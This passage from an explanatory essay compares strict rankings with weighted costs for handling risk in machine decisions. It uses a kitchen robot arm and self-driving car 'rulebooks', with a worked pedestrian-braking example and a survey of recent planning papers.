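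Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) argues that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance. Smith takes two ideas from the paper. Each kind of value gets its own score, so that software can compare lives first and headaches second, and the agent may ignore risks that are small enough. Smith worries that ignoring small risks could undermine the whole method, and proposes judging a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how probable it is. A designer might then ignore the risk of an injury that required several strange failures at once, but not the risk of one caused by a person reaching for the salt. This approach would still require someone to decide what counts as normal in a kitchen.

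### Ranks and weights in automated driving

Engineers who program self-driving cars face a practical form of this dispute. They can rank the rules, so that no gain on a lower rule justifies breaking a higher one, or they can weight the rules and minimise the weighted total of violations.

A strict ranking gives too much importance to tiny risks. If the kitchen arm always put the person before the laptop, it would carry water over the laptop to reduce the chance of an injury from two in a billion to one in a billion. An engineer using weights might instead set the cost of an injury at $10 million. That reduction in risk would be worth one cent, while a 2% chance of ruining a $1,200 laptop would cost $24, so the arm would protect the laptop. The weights would also allow the arm to injure someone to save more than $10 million of property, but few kitchens contain that much. In almost any kitchen,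 the arm would never accept a certain injury to save property, just as under a ranking.

Wongpiromsarn combines the two approaches in a "rulebook". Each rule has a rank, a way of measuring risk and an acceptable level of risk. The software treats all options below that level as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide among them. Two rules can also have equal rank, or no ranking between them, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals. An ordinary weighted sum corresponds to giving every rule equal rank.

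The main example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows, some may assume it is giving way and step into the road. The table measures harm as the square of the impact speed.

| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed | Average harm | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 | None |
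| Brake gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | Slight delay |
| Brake hard | 2% | No impact | 0 | Delay and discomfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | No impact | 0 | Departs from the lane's centre |

If the car brakes gently instead of keeping going, a collision is less severe but ten times as likely, so the average harm is almost eight times as high. A safety filter that only reduced speed near people would make this situation worse.

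The rulebook puts avoiding collisions first, keeping to the lane second, and traffic flow and comfort below both. The ranking of these priorities never changes, but which of the four options is best depends on the risk the engineer accepts. If the engineer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going. Under a stricter limit, it should brake hard or move sideways, depending on how far it may depart from its lane. If the engineer considers only the worst case and accepts an impact at 13.2 metres per second but not at 15, braking gently is best. Moving sideways is safe only if the space beside the car is empty. Wongpiromsarn mentions a crash in Romania in which a Tesla swerved to avoid a person lying in the road and hit an oncoming car.

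The car's choice is just as sensitive to weights. Suppose the penalty for leaving the lane is 30 per metre, the other minor effects have a weight of 1, and the average harm from collisions has a weight of 100. The total penalty is then 22.5 for keeping going, 27.25 for braking hard and 30 for moving sideways, so the car keeps going. With a collision weight of 150, the penalty for keeping going rises to 33.75 and the car brakes hard. An engineer has to choose a number under either approach, but a regulator can much more easily understand and dispute "at most one collision in 1,000 such encounters" than "a weight of 150".

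The two methods overlap because the right weights can sometimes reproduce a ranking. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) draws on earlier research into finding such weights. Other recent work aims to make ranked rules practical. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a motion planner that breaks ranked rules as little as possible. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) combines a rulebook with slack variables in a driving controller, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies rulebooks to control under uncertainty.

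The ranking may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, sorts its rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and offers its ordering of them only as a baseline because different driving conditions require different priorities. In the kitchen, keeping the cup away from the laptop normally matters more than delivering the water quickly, but not if the person at the table is choking.
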